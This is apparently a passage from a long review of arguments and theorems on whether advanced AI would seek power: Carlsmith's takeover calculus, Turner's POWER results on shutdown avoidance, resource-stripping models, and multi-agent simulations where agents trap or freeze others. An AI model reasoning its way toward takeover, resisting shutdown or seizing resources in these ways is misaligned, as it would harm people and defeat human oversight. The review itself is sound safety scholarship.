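Defenders also argue that an AI's goals may have no natural stopping point. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People will fight for air when they run short of it but don't stockpile it when they have enough, whereas their wish to make the world better has no such limit. An agent with both kinds of preference can always use more resources, because one unlimited preference is enough. The more complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one of them is unlimited. Even an AI that only wanted a certain car to be red could keep checking its colour, like Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips, and could build defences against anyone who might repaint the car.

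Yudkowsky and Soares compare people's position to that of chimpanzees. Humans destroy chimpanzee habitat because they want land and wood and can take the chimpanzees' territory without giving up their own, not out of malice or because they have run out of space. An AI could similarly use both the Earth and everything beyond it. It would lose little by sparing the Earth, but it would still need a reason to accept that loss.

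Grace accepts much of this for an agent that always maximises. Suppose one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both people, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, the two will compete for it. She doubts whether useful AI systems will maximise in this way. A system might tidy a house reliably by following a huge number of simple rules, without looking for new ways to make houses tidier. People also tend to prefer employees who predictably keep to their roles, so there may be less demand for maximisers than the argument assumes.

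Even a maximiser with an unlimited preference may have other preferences that restrain it. Carlsmith imagines someone who cares about spending the coming week with their family and about making one paperclip. Taking over the world would let them check the paperclip forever, but it would require a month away from home. So they stay home and remain slightly less sure that the paperclip exists. Yudkowsky and Soares's point about unlimited preferences implies that an agent would always have some use for more, but it doesn't establish what the agent would give up to get it.

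### A difference in kind or in degree

The critics' position would be safest if wanting a little power and wanting all of it were different kinds of motive. An observer could then grant that nearly every agent has the first and still deny that many have the second. Carlsmith's 2025 essay gives a way to test this. An employee is considering hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how happy she is in her job, how much she wants the money under those conditions, how much she minds lying and stealing, how much she fears failure, and how likely she is to succeed. On the simplest way of combining these (Carlsmith doesn't assume that they combine so neatly), she will steal if

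*p*(*G* − *C*) + (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*

where *p* is the chance of success, *G* is the value to her of having the money, *C* is the cost to her of what she must do to get it, *F* is the value of a failed attempt, and *S* is the value of carrying on as normal.

An AI deciding whether to take over the world would weigh the same quantities, and a change in any of them could change its choice. Suppose an AI wants exactly one paperclip and is already 99.9% sure that it has made it. Taking over could raise that certainty by at most 0.1 percentage points, so even a 1% risk of failing and having the paperclip destroyed would make the attempt a mistake. Suppose instead that the AI wants as many paperclips as possible, and expects a million from trade and a billion from a successful takeover. Even if failure would leave it with none, the attempt is worthwhile at any chance of success above one in a thousand.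 An open-ended goal can therefore make an agent accept very poor odds.

When takeover is easy, even a modest goal may give an AI reason to attempt it. If an AI is almost certain to succeed and has many possible routes, it has little reason to fear failure and can probably find a route it doesn't mind taking. The condition then reduces to *G* > *S*, so even a slight preference for having taken over is enough to favor trying. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on this case. He finds it worryingly plausible that a superintelligent AI could reach such a position, though people may be able to prevent it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* similarly argues that satisfying an AI's modest wants might keep it cooperative for now, but that such systems would still be at high risk of taking control once they are vastly more powerful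 than humanity.

The motive therefore seems to differ only in degree, though behaviour may change abruptly. Carlsmith notes that a takeover could begin with AI systems seeking somewhat more freedom or better odds of survival, but he expects them to aim directly at takeover at some point. He adds that human rebellions are often all-or-nothing. An AI might trade honestly with everyone while a takeover attempt is not quite worthwhile, then attempt one when its chances improve slightly.

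The exception would be an agent that refused to do certain things whatever it stood to gain. In the formula, *C* would then be infinite for every route that involved them. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank comes close to this, although he admits he sometimes bends his scruples. Carlsmith worries that a very capable AI with a firm rule against lying or killing might find a way to take over that didn't count as either by its own definitions. If only a few routes were open, even fairly crude training against deception and harm might block them.

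The remaining disagreement is about how good the peaceful option would be. One commenter on Carlsmith's 2024 essay expects that option to be worth close to nothing to an AI that shares almost none of our values, partly because people couldn't reliably promise it a share of the future in return for cooperating. Barnett argues that as taking over becomes easier, its advantage over compromise may also shrink. This might be because a stronger AI could negotiate better terms, which would raise *S* along with *p*. But the terms could keep improving only as long as people had something to offer that the AI couldn't take.

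## Theorems about one agent and its resources

Examples such as the mathematician and the chess player show that power is more useful for some goals than for others, but they can't show whether it is useful for most goals. Since the mid-2010s, several researchers have tried to address that question with proofs. They describe an ideal agent in a simplified world, consider the many goals it might have, and work out which choices are best for most of those goals. The main critics accept the proofs but dispute what they imply about real AI systems.

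### POWER with one agent

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes, the standard model for reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for what it does). A Markov decision process has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. The discount rate *γ*, between 0 and 1, represents the agent's patience. A reward one step away counts *γ* times as much as the same reward now, a reward two steps away *γ*² times as much, and so on. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy earns the largest possible total of discounted rewards.

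POWER measures how well an agent in a given state could do, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = [(1 − *γ*) / *γ*] × average of [*V*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for state *s*, *V*(*s*, *γ*) is the discounted total reward that an optimal policy earns starting from *s*, and the average is over randomly drawn reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can no longer affect the reward for the state it is already in. The fraction in front turns the total into a per-step figure, which stops it from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1.

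Suppose an agent is at a fork. The left path leads to an end state, A, which the agent can never leave. The right path leads to a junction, from which the agent can move to any of three other end states, B, C or D. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In A, the agent earns the same reward *r* at every step, for a total of *r*/(1 − *γ*). Subtracting the first *r* and multiplying by the fraction gives *r*, so the POWER of A is the average value of *r*, which is 0.5. At the junction, the agent can choose the best of three end states. The highest of *n* such numbers averages *n*/(*n* + 1), so the junction's POWER is 0.75.

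A very patient agent gives little weight to the reward for passing through the junction. It goes to the end state with the highest reward, which is equally likely to be any of the four, so going right is optimal for three quarters of reward functions. An agent with *γ* = 0 considers only the reward at the next step. It compares A with the junction and is equally likely to prefer either. The tendency to keep options open therefore depends on the agent valuing long-term reward.

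This result doesn't depend on the rewards being uniformly random. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and the highest reward is on the right in 18 of them. Turner and colleagues use "most" to refer to this kind of count. The left can never be favoured in more assignments than the right, because swapping A's and B's rewards turns each assignment that favours the left into a distinct one that favours the right. The right is also favoured when C or D has the highest reward. The general theorem is that an agent maximising its average reward will tend to end up in one set of long-run outcomes rather than another if the first contains a relabelled copy of the second.

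Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, like A. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding it. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who stays alive can reach thousands of long-run outcomes, while a player caught by a ghost is stuck with one. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's own scoring. The same theorem implies that a robot will tend not to stay forever at any particular spot on the floor. Shutdown differs from those spots only in that the robot can't leave it after entering.

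It isn't true by definition that optimal agents seek POWER. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues describe, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. Yet going north-east is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because the northern route is a detour for them. Having more options raises the average result across reward functions, but an agent with a particular goal may do better by taking a more direct route to it.

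These theorems involve only one agent. Going right gives the agent at the fork a POWER of 0.75 instead of 0.5, but the model contains no one else whose POWER could fall as a result. A model like this could include people only as part of the rule for what happens next, as it might include the weather. The step from seeking POWER to harming others, which Thorstad questions, therefore remains a conjecture, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet understand formally when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else. Studying that requires a model with several agents, each with its own POWER.

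### What a count of goals can predict

No real AI system follows an optimal policy in a complicated world. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore replaces optimality with a much weaker condition, roughly that changing a setting can redirect the system from one outcome to another. One of its examples is a procedure with six settings that chooses A on setting 1 and B on the other five, so it chooses B on most settings without optimising anything. A procedure that chose A on every setting would fail the condition.

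This answers the objection about optimality well, but it also shows how little "tends to" means here. The procedure chooses B on most of its settings, but someone who always uses setting 1 will always get A. To predict what AI systems will do, we also need to know how they get their goals. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different training rewards would give a system different internal goals, so training would produce power-seeking for most choices of reward. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that this goes well beyond what they proved and needs its own argument.

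Thorstad illustrates the gap with his own values. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives someone who prefers robbery, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become that person. If we add blackmail and murder as options, most ways of shuffling his values favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. Similarly, an AI system that learns its values from reasonably good training may be unlikely to end up with a shuffled version of them, however many shuffled versions there are.

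Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that some permutations may be likelier than others. But they worry that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The count is then useful as a measure of how rare such functions are. The count should worry us if designers have little control over a system's goals, and much less if training usually gets close to the goals they intended.

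The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If the left path at the fork led to ten such states instead of one, it would have a POWER of about 0.91, and going left would be optimal for 10 out of every 13 reward functions. Either agents would really choose Dreamland, in which case there is an easy way to make them safe, or they would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, in which case the number of states on each side is not a good guide to what an agent would do.

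The most natural reply is that a working AI system's goals might plausibly concern the differences among the futures open to it, but not the differences among sheep-counting states. This is reasonable, but it assumes something about which goals are plausible, and the theorem was supposed to hold without such an assumption.

### Stripping a region of its resources

An earlier paper, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), models resources explicitly. It divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. The actions available in a region depend on the resources the agent has put there, and they may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and follows the feasible plan that gives the highest sum of these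 values.

A "cheap lunch" is a plan within one region that gives back whatever resources it uses and at some point yields new ones. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually repay the energy used to make them. Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region, meaning that it values every state of the region equally. The first theorem is that if a cheap lunch there doesn't interfere with an optimal plan, some optimal plan takes resources from the region. The second is that if the yield would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without any outside resources, *every* optimal plan takes resources from the region. The third extends this to an agent that cares about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose by changing the region's state.

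These theorems don't distinguish between taking and buying. A plan to buy ore would satisfy the second theorem just as well as a plan to seize it, because either way the agent gets new resources from the region. The agent could also satisfy the theorem by getting only some of the region's resources and leaving plenty behind.

The more alarming result comes from an example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, each 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or vice versa. It wants as many 1s as possible, though it may care more about some regions than others.

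Suppose there are two regions of three bits each. People live in the first, which starts as 1 0 1, and the agent doesn't care about it. The second starts as 0 0 0, and each 1 there is worth one point to the agent. Using only the second region, the agent can burn one bit and use the energy to change another to a 1, scoring one point. But if it burns all three of the people's bits, it can change all three bits in the second region and score three.

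Now suppose that the agent does care about the people's region, and that each 1 there is worth *w* points. It has three plans worth considering:

- Burning everything in the people's region still scores 3.
- Keeping the two 1s there and burning only the 0 scores 2 + 2*w*.
- Changing the 0 to a 1, using energy from the second region, scores 1 + 3*w*.

If *w* is less than ½, the agent burns everything in the region. If *w* is between ½ and 1, it burns the 0 and keeps the 1s, and if *w* is more than 1, it fills the region with 1s. The original pattern, 1 0 1, doesn't survive in any of these cases. Even an agent that cared a great deal about the region would disappoint people who wanted it left as it was, because the agent would value 1s rather than the existing pattern.

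### Trade until force pays more

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that such agents will trade and cooperate only while this brings them more than force or other means would. Some writers had argued that trade and cooperation are convergent instrumental goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept this for a machine that isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole, but they expect a machine with a decisive strategic advantage to take what it wants unless it has some particular reason not to.

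This prediction follows from the model's assumption that the agent is a maximiser. If such an agent is indifferent to people, it will switch from trade to force as soon as force yields even slightly more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real systems can't literally maximise, but they expect that a sufficiently powerful system that came close to maximising would do the same if it could work out how.

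Adding up the value of each region separately also matters, since it means the agent can't value something in one region because of what is happening in another. For example, an AI that wanted a living human audience for its plays would have a reason to protect people wherever they were, but no sum of separate values for the theatre and the town could represent that wish.

The model treats people only as part of their region. It can represent their resistance or retaliation only as a lower yield from attacking them. According to the paper, the model can handle other agents only if we assume that the agent has some general way of predicting the results of its actions. So the model takes as given how much force yields compared with trade, which is what critics and defenders disagree about.

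The model implies that an AI system would use the resources of both the Earth and space unless stripping the Earth took more resources than it yielded. The paper describes such a net loss as implausible, given how much energy is available at the Earth's surface. Yudkowsky and Soares later made a similar argument. The argument works within the model because the agent acts in every region at every step and cares only about the final result, so using the Earth doesn't delay its use of the asteroids. A real AI system with a limited number of machines might do better to use them elsewhere, at least at first.

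Thorstad doesn't find the first two theorems surprising, because they concern agents that don't care about people. He compares this to his own treatment of coffee beans, which he grinds every morning because he cares little about their welfare. An argument about a wide range of AI systems also has to cover those that do care about people. The third theorem covers some of these, but it shows only that they will sometimes move resources from one place to another, as most of us do and often should, not that they will do so on a catastrophic scale. Thorstad adds that designers could give the human region a high weight, in which case the agent might bring resources into it.

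In the Bit Universe, an agent that values 1s will still overwrite a 0 that people wanted to keep, which suggests why a high weight might not be enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think we are likely in this situation because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. Thorstad is right that the theorems don't support this claim, which is about AI systems and human values. He also suggests some simple safeguards, such as having an AI system estimate the probability that people would judge an act non-catastrophic and rule the act out if that probability is too low.

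Benson-Tilsen and Soares are closer to Thorstad here than they may seem, because they recommend either not building maximisers or giving them goals that capture what people care about. They disagree with Thorstad about how difficult this would be, and the model provides no evidence on that question.

### Comparing options without knowing the goal

Tarsney looks for a more general result that doesn't depend on rewards at every step or on a universe divided into regions. In this model, an agent makes a series of choices, with chance events along the way, and reaches a final outcome. At any point, each available strategy leads to each outcome with some probability. The agent has more power in one situation than in another if its strategies there offer a wider range of these probabilities. Tarsney then asks what a "random agent" would do, meaning one that maximises expected utility but whose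 goals we know almost nothing about.

If one option allows everything that another does and something more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger option extends what the agent can do in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent is almost certain to choose it, even at some small risk of a bad outcome. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that stays alive can usually bring about whatever would have happened without it by doing nothing.

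These results avoid the problem of Dreamland because they rely on the larger set of possibilities actually containing the smaller one, not on counting relabelled states. An agent that can count sheep while awake would lose options by entering Dreamland, however many sheep-counting states it contains.

But real options are rarely so easy to rank, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict what a random agent will choose. For example, an agent facing four possible outcomes might have to choose between two kinds of influence. A veto rules out one outcome and leaves each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. A boost raises the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. If the agent values three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, the veto is worth 1 to it and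 the boost 5/6. If it values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0, the veto is worth 1/3 and the boost 1/2. So we can't say which option gives more power, in any sense that would predict the agent's choice, without knowing how many of the outcomes would satisfy it.

This problem disappears when one of the options is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser could do better, whether it was easy or hard to please. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in what the agent can do makes only a small difference to how well it expects to do. However, Tarsney notes that an agent might turn down such power if it was already doing very well or if the downsides of seeking it were too great. And in a world with many strong parties, where nobody could get close to absolute power, we may learn rather little from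 the theorems.

### Whether power is worth pursuing

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses a similar method but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about, and asks which choices she is more likely than chance to make. Sia will be somewhat biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, and give her more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or towards acquiring resources or technology. For example, if Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would delay the delivery.

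Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than it seems. Staying alive often does leave an agent with more choices, and in those cases both would expect a bias towards it. But Gallow argues that staying alive and having more choices don't always go together, and that the bias may be slight, since an option can be more likely than each of its alternatives and still be unlikely.

The biases can also conflict. Discussing an earlier draft, Gallow explained that Sia is somewhat more likely to make an early move that opens up more choices, because more of her possible plans include it. But those plans also tend to leave more to chance, which makes her somewhat less likely to make it. Gallow had no idea which bias would be stronger in a given case. Thorstad also reports Gallow arguing that disempowering people might not keep Sia's options open, because it could leave her with fewer agents to interact with.

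Like Thorstad, Gallow separates what is useful to have from what an agent will pursue. If power means the ability to get what you want with no downside, it is worth having, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney answers that the theorems aren't quite so trivial, because they imply that agents will sometimes accept downsides or take risks to get power. How much they would accept is a separate question. Some people suggest that gaining power would have little downside for a superintelligence, but Gallow points out that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this suggestion already assumes something about the superintelligence's desires.

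Tarsney thinks that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about, and that it would be most useful to know how likely the agent would be to try when its odds were poor and it had a lot to lose by failing. Finding out would require a realistic estimate of what such an agent might want, and we still wouldn't know whether its success would reduce anyone else's power. Gallow sees no reason to think that Sia's power and humanity's would be zero-sum if power is relative to each party's ends. Tarsney's pizza example suggests that one agent's gain can be another's loss when they want different things, but Tarsney leaves it to others to work out formally when an agent would have reason to disempower other agents.

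## Theorems and simulations with several agents

The single-agent theorems don't include anyone whose power might fall as the agent's rises. Turner, who led the work on POWER, conjectured that for most goals unlike ours, the best plan would involve disempowering us. He reasoned that agents who all want control over the future can't all have it. Suppose you build a settlement by a river, and a stranger seizes it, fortifies it and hires guards. You can now farm there only if the stranger lets you. Turner expects power-seekers to come into conflict eventually, even if they start on opposite sides of the world and take a long time to meet.

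Two agents with identical reward functions can still compete. If each earns a reward for drinking coffee, they will compete for the coffee because each wants to drink it itself. Their goals would align only if they wanted the same outcome, including who drinks the coffee.

Turner also described a world in which the conjecture fails. It has two halves that can never affect each other. You are in one half and an AI is in the other, and you choose the AI's goal at the start. Its utility is the value of what happens in its half plus the value of what happens in yours. Since nothing it does can change your half, your half adds the same amount to every plan's score and doesn't affect which plan is best. The AI therefore has no reason to kill you or seek power over you, however badly you chose its goal, assuming it considers only what its actions cause. It might still fill its own half with something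 worthless.

The danger therefore depends on the agent's surroundings as well as its goals. Real AI systems share a planet with people, so it is useful to ask how strongly one party's actions affect what the other can achieve. This is harder to study than the case of one agent because, as *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) explains, no policy is optimal regardless of what the other agents do. Any measure of an agent's POWER must therefore assume something about how the others will behave.

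### POWER in games

Stavrianos makes the simplest assumption, that everyone else's strategy stays fixed. A player's POWER is then the highest reward they could expect by changing only their own strategy, averaged over the goals they might have.

The main theorem covers constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to *c*. In these games, the players' POWERs add up to at least *c*, and to exactly *c* only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone. This is because each player's POWER is at least as large as the reward they expect, and the expected rewards add up to *c*. Any excess over *c* is reward that players miss by playing badly.

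In the game of matching pennies, two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. Even wins 1 from Odd if the coins match, and Odd wins 1 from Even if they don't. At equilibrium, both choose heads or tails with equal probability. Neither can then expect more than 0 whatever they do, so each has a POWER of 0, and the sum is 0. Suppose Even starts playing heads three times out of four. Odd could then win 0.5 per round on average by always playing tails, so Odd's POWER rises to 0.5. As long as Odd keeps choosing with equal probability, Even's POWER stays at 0, and the sum is 0.5. If Even always played heads, the sum would be 1.

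Chess is similar. Two beginners can both have the power to win, because a strong player who took either one's place would beat the other. As they improve, each loses the chance to exploit the other's mistakes. Stavrianos concludes that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter, which fits Turner's suggestion that agents don't fight over resources until they are sufficiently advanced.

The theorem assumes a fixed total, so it doesn't show whether dealings between people and AI systems have one. The measure also gives strange results when one player is much better than the other. Suppose Odd notices Even's habit and switches to tails every time. Odd now wins 0.5 per round and has a POWER of 0.5. But Even's POWER rises to 1, because Even could win every round by switching to tails as well. The loser has twice as much POWER as the winner because the definition counts the best available reply,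 even if the player would never find it. The measure could therefore greatly overstate the power of people facing an AI system they can't outthink.

Common-payoff games, in which all players receive the same reward, are the other extreme. Stavrianos suspects, but doesn't prove, that the players' POWERs then add up to what each would have in their best case, summed over all players. If Even and Odd both won 1 when the coins matched and lost 1 when they didn't, and both always played heads, each would have a POWER of 1. But the conjecture can't hold for every way of playing the game. If both chose at random, neither could expect more than 0 by changing strategy alone, so the sum would be 0. Players with identical goals can all have a lot of power at once, but they may need to coordinate.

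### An AI trained against a fixed human

People and AI systems will probably have goals that are neither identical nor directly opposed. In 2022 Harris and Suo simulated the cases in between. Their human agent first learns the best policy for each of many reward functions, while the AI moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze the human's policies and train the AI to respond optimally to each one. This represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their policies are effectively fixed while it learns.

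POWER is an average, much as in the single-agent formula, but taken over many pairs of reward functions. The human's POWER depends on what its frozen policies earn after the AI has adapted to them. This avoids the problem with matching pennies, since the calculation doesn't count replies the human will never make.

The first world is a three-by-three grid. Each of the two agents can be in any of the nine cells, so there are 81 joint states. The agents can share a cell and pass through each other. A reward function assigns a random number between 0 and 1 to each joint state.

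When the two agents always had the same reward function, the human had the most POWER when both were in the centre, where they had the most options. It had slightly more POWER with the AI in the centre and itself in a corner (0.921) than with the positions reversed (0.914), because the AI was better at pursuing their shared goal. The two agents' POWERs were identical in every state, so the correlation between them was 1.

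When the reward functions were unrelated, the human had the most POWER when it was in the centre and the AI was in a corner. The human's POWER fell as the AI's options increased. The AI's own POWER hardly depended on where the human was, apparently because the AI could exploit the human's fixed policy from almost anywhere. Across the 81 states, the correlation between the two agents' POWERs was about −0.5, although their rewards were uncorrelated. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

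They then tested how similar the goals had to be to prevent it. With probability *β*, they gave both agents the same reward function, and otherwise they drew two unrelated ones, which makes *β* the correlation between the agents' rewards. The correlation between the agents' POWERs rose steadily with *β* and reached zero at about *β* = 0.2. This threshold depends heavily on how the goals are mixed, so it isn't an estimate of how closely a real AI system's goals would have to match ours.

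The agents have opposed interests even though they can't touch each other, because the rewards are attached to joint states. The human cares where the AI is, so every move by the AI changes what the human's own position is worth. If each agent's rewards depended only on its own cell, neither could affect the other, as with the inhabitants of Turner's two halves, and the correlation between their POWERs would be zero. The experiment therefore models parties who want different outcomes for the same world, like Tarsney's friends who disagree about the pizza. It doesn't include anything that one agent can use up.

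### Blocking the corridor

A second set of experiments, in a maze of 31 cells and again with unrelated goals, also found a negative correlation. Harris and Suo then added a rule that the agents couldn't occupy the same cell, so that one could block the other.

The effect depended on how far ahead the agents looked. Short-sighted agents both had less POWER when they were next to each other, since each restricted the other's next move. Both therefore preferred to keep their distance, which made their interests less opposed than without the rule, though the correlation was still negative. For far-sighted agents, the rule made their interests more opposed. The AI had the most POWER when it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, which left the human with relatively little. Signs of this tactic appeared quite suddenly as the researchers made the agents more far-sighted. The AI valued controlling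 the exit because it helped with enough of its goals, not because it wanted the human to suffer.

This is a clear example of an agent gaining power-to by reducing someone else's, and nobody programmed the tactic in. But the human can't learn that the corridor is dangerous. The two agents also can't communicate, make promises or trade, so the human can't offer the AI anything in return for being let out. The AI also has perfect information about the relevant parts of the human's behaviour. Harris and Suo say their conclusions are based on anecdotal examples, not a systematic investigation, and that they reported only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran.

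A negative correlation means that states that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other, not that the human lost power overall. If the AI's arrival had doubled the human's POWER in all 81 states, the correlation would still have been −0.5. Agents can also come into conflict when the correlation is positive. For example, two friends playing the video game Minecraft may both benefit from most of what they build together, but only one of them can mine a particular block of gold.

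### What a bystander loses

To tell whether someone has lost power, we have to compare the power they have with what they would otherwise have had. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) make this comparison in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, where they train an AI assistant to help one user and measure the effect on a bystander. They measure power as empowerment, the amount of information an agent's actions give about the state of the world a few steps later (three in these experiments). If the same things will happen whatever the bystander does, the bystander's empowerment is zero. They count the bystander as disempowered if its empowerment over the whole run is lower than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random.

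The world is a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each try to reach a goal cell, and a new goal appears whenever they succeed. One type of assistant tries to maximise the user's empowerment, while the other infers the user's current goal and helps the user reach it. Yang and colleagues tested both types with four sets of abilities, on 100 random layouts per set. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

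| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

None of these assistants was trained to harm the bystander, whose empowerment played no part in their training. The assistant that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The assistant that maximised empowerment already modelled the bystander's movements as random, so it had less reason to stop them.

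More ability didn't always lead to more harm. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander less often when it could move any box than when it could move only boxes next to it, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without obstructing the bystander. This supports the critics' view that a capable agent may have many harmless ways to achieve its goal. But the 96% figure shows what can happen when a harmful way is slightly more convenient and the agent places no value on avoiding it.

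The comparison with a random assistant makes some of these losses hard to interpret. In one layout the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant left the box there because moving it wouldn't help the user. An assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box by accident, so by this measure the trained assistant disempowered the bystander, even though it took nothing away. The percentages also don't measure how much the bystanders lost. And like the human in the maze, the bystanders couldn't learn to respond.

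### Scarcity and aggression

Other simulations let every agent learn. In the best-known early example, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of agents to play a game called Gathering. The players collect apples, which grow back after a delay, and can fire a beam at each other. A player hit twice disappears from the game for a while. Removing a rival earns nothing in itself, but it leaves the attacker alone with the apples.

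The agents learned to attack often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed a rival for a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful. Agents that cared more about future rewards were more aggressive, because an attack pays off only later. But when apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even these patient agents didn't learn to attack. Both sides would expect this result. Critics can point out that abundance removed the motive to attack, and defenders can answer that an agent with a use for unlimited apples would never have enough.

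Larger neural networks made the agents more aggressive in Gathering, since aiming at a rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey and earn more if they are close together when one catches it. Larger networks made these agents more cooperative, because hunting together was the harder skill. Greater ability therefore helps agents learn whichever profitable behaviour is harder, whether that is conflict or cooperation. These networks were tiny by today's standards, with two layers of 32 units, so the result is better evidence about the two games than about advanced AI.

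*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses Gathering to study policies that language models write. It notes that aggression wastes time and lowers the players' total reward. The aggressor therefore gains less than the victim loses. If the players could bargain, the victim could in principle give the aggressor some reward to stop, and both would be better off, but the game gives them no way to make such a deal.

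*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures how much agents would have to share before selfish learners began to cooperate. In one of its games, up to seven agents harvest apples that grow back more slowly as a patch empties, and not at all once it is bare. Groups of two to four did well without sharing. With five or more, the agents stripped the patches and everyone ended up worse off, even though no single agent took control.

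The researchers then made each agent keep only a fraction of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others. With seven agents, cooperation returned when each kept about 29%. At that level, an apple an agent collected was worth about two and a half times as much to it as one collected by another agent. In another game, where an agent has to clean a river before apples will grow, the figure was about 25%. One agent became a full-time cleaner and got all its reward from its share of the others' apples. Partly shared interests were enough for cooperation, as in the three-by-three grid, although the agents had to give up most of what they earned.

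In a third game, even a selfish agent gained in the long run by eating the mushrooms that benefited everyone, because eating them made more of that kind grow. The game was therefore not the dilemma it appeared to be, but the agents usually missed this unless they had first practised in smaller groups. Agents can thus appear to have conflicting interests because they haven't discovered that cooperation benefits them. More capable agents might be better at discovering this.

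It is still unknown whether scarcity changes how much sharing is necessary, a question Willis and colleagues leave to future work. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes an experiment in which agents value one another's success according to how many "genes" they share. It predicts that any shared gene will be enough for cooperation when resources are plentiful, but that under scarcity agents may help only close relatives and attack the rest.

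Scarcity can also hurt everyone without any aggression. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studied AI agents that must each decide whether to use a shared resource without knowing its capacity. For example, hospital monitors and pumps from different manufacturers might send data over a single wireless channel. When the resource was scarce, overload was worse if the agents ran on different models and learned from experience, but less severe when they formed tribes.

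In all these games the agents compete for apples or bandwidth, and they cannot carry an advantage into the next round. Papazyan (2024), in *Power Consolidation in Groups*, analyses a society in which agents can. Many family lines accumulate power, which increases their chance of winning conflicts over resources. In large societies where nothing checks this competition, power and resources inevitably become concentrated in a few lines. The model defines power as an advantage in conflict, so it assumes that power is positional. The analysis therefore shows where such competition leads, but not whether AI systems would gain power by competing in this way.

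### Limiting one agent's power over another

If conflict depends partly on how agents can affect one another, designers might be able to reduce it by changing that. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, define one agent's power over another as the most it could cost the other by acting against it for a single step. They then train agents to maximise

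task reward − *λ* × (others' power over the agent)

where *λ* sets how much the agent minds being vulnerable. Suppose one option earns 3, but your partner could reduce this to 0, while another earns 2 whatever your partner does. The first scores 3 − 3*λ* and the second scores 2, so you should choose the safer option if *λ* is more than 1/3. Li and Dennis prove that an equilibrium always exists when every agent makes this trade-off, even if the agents have different goals.

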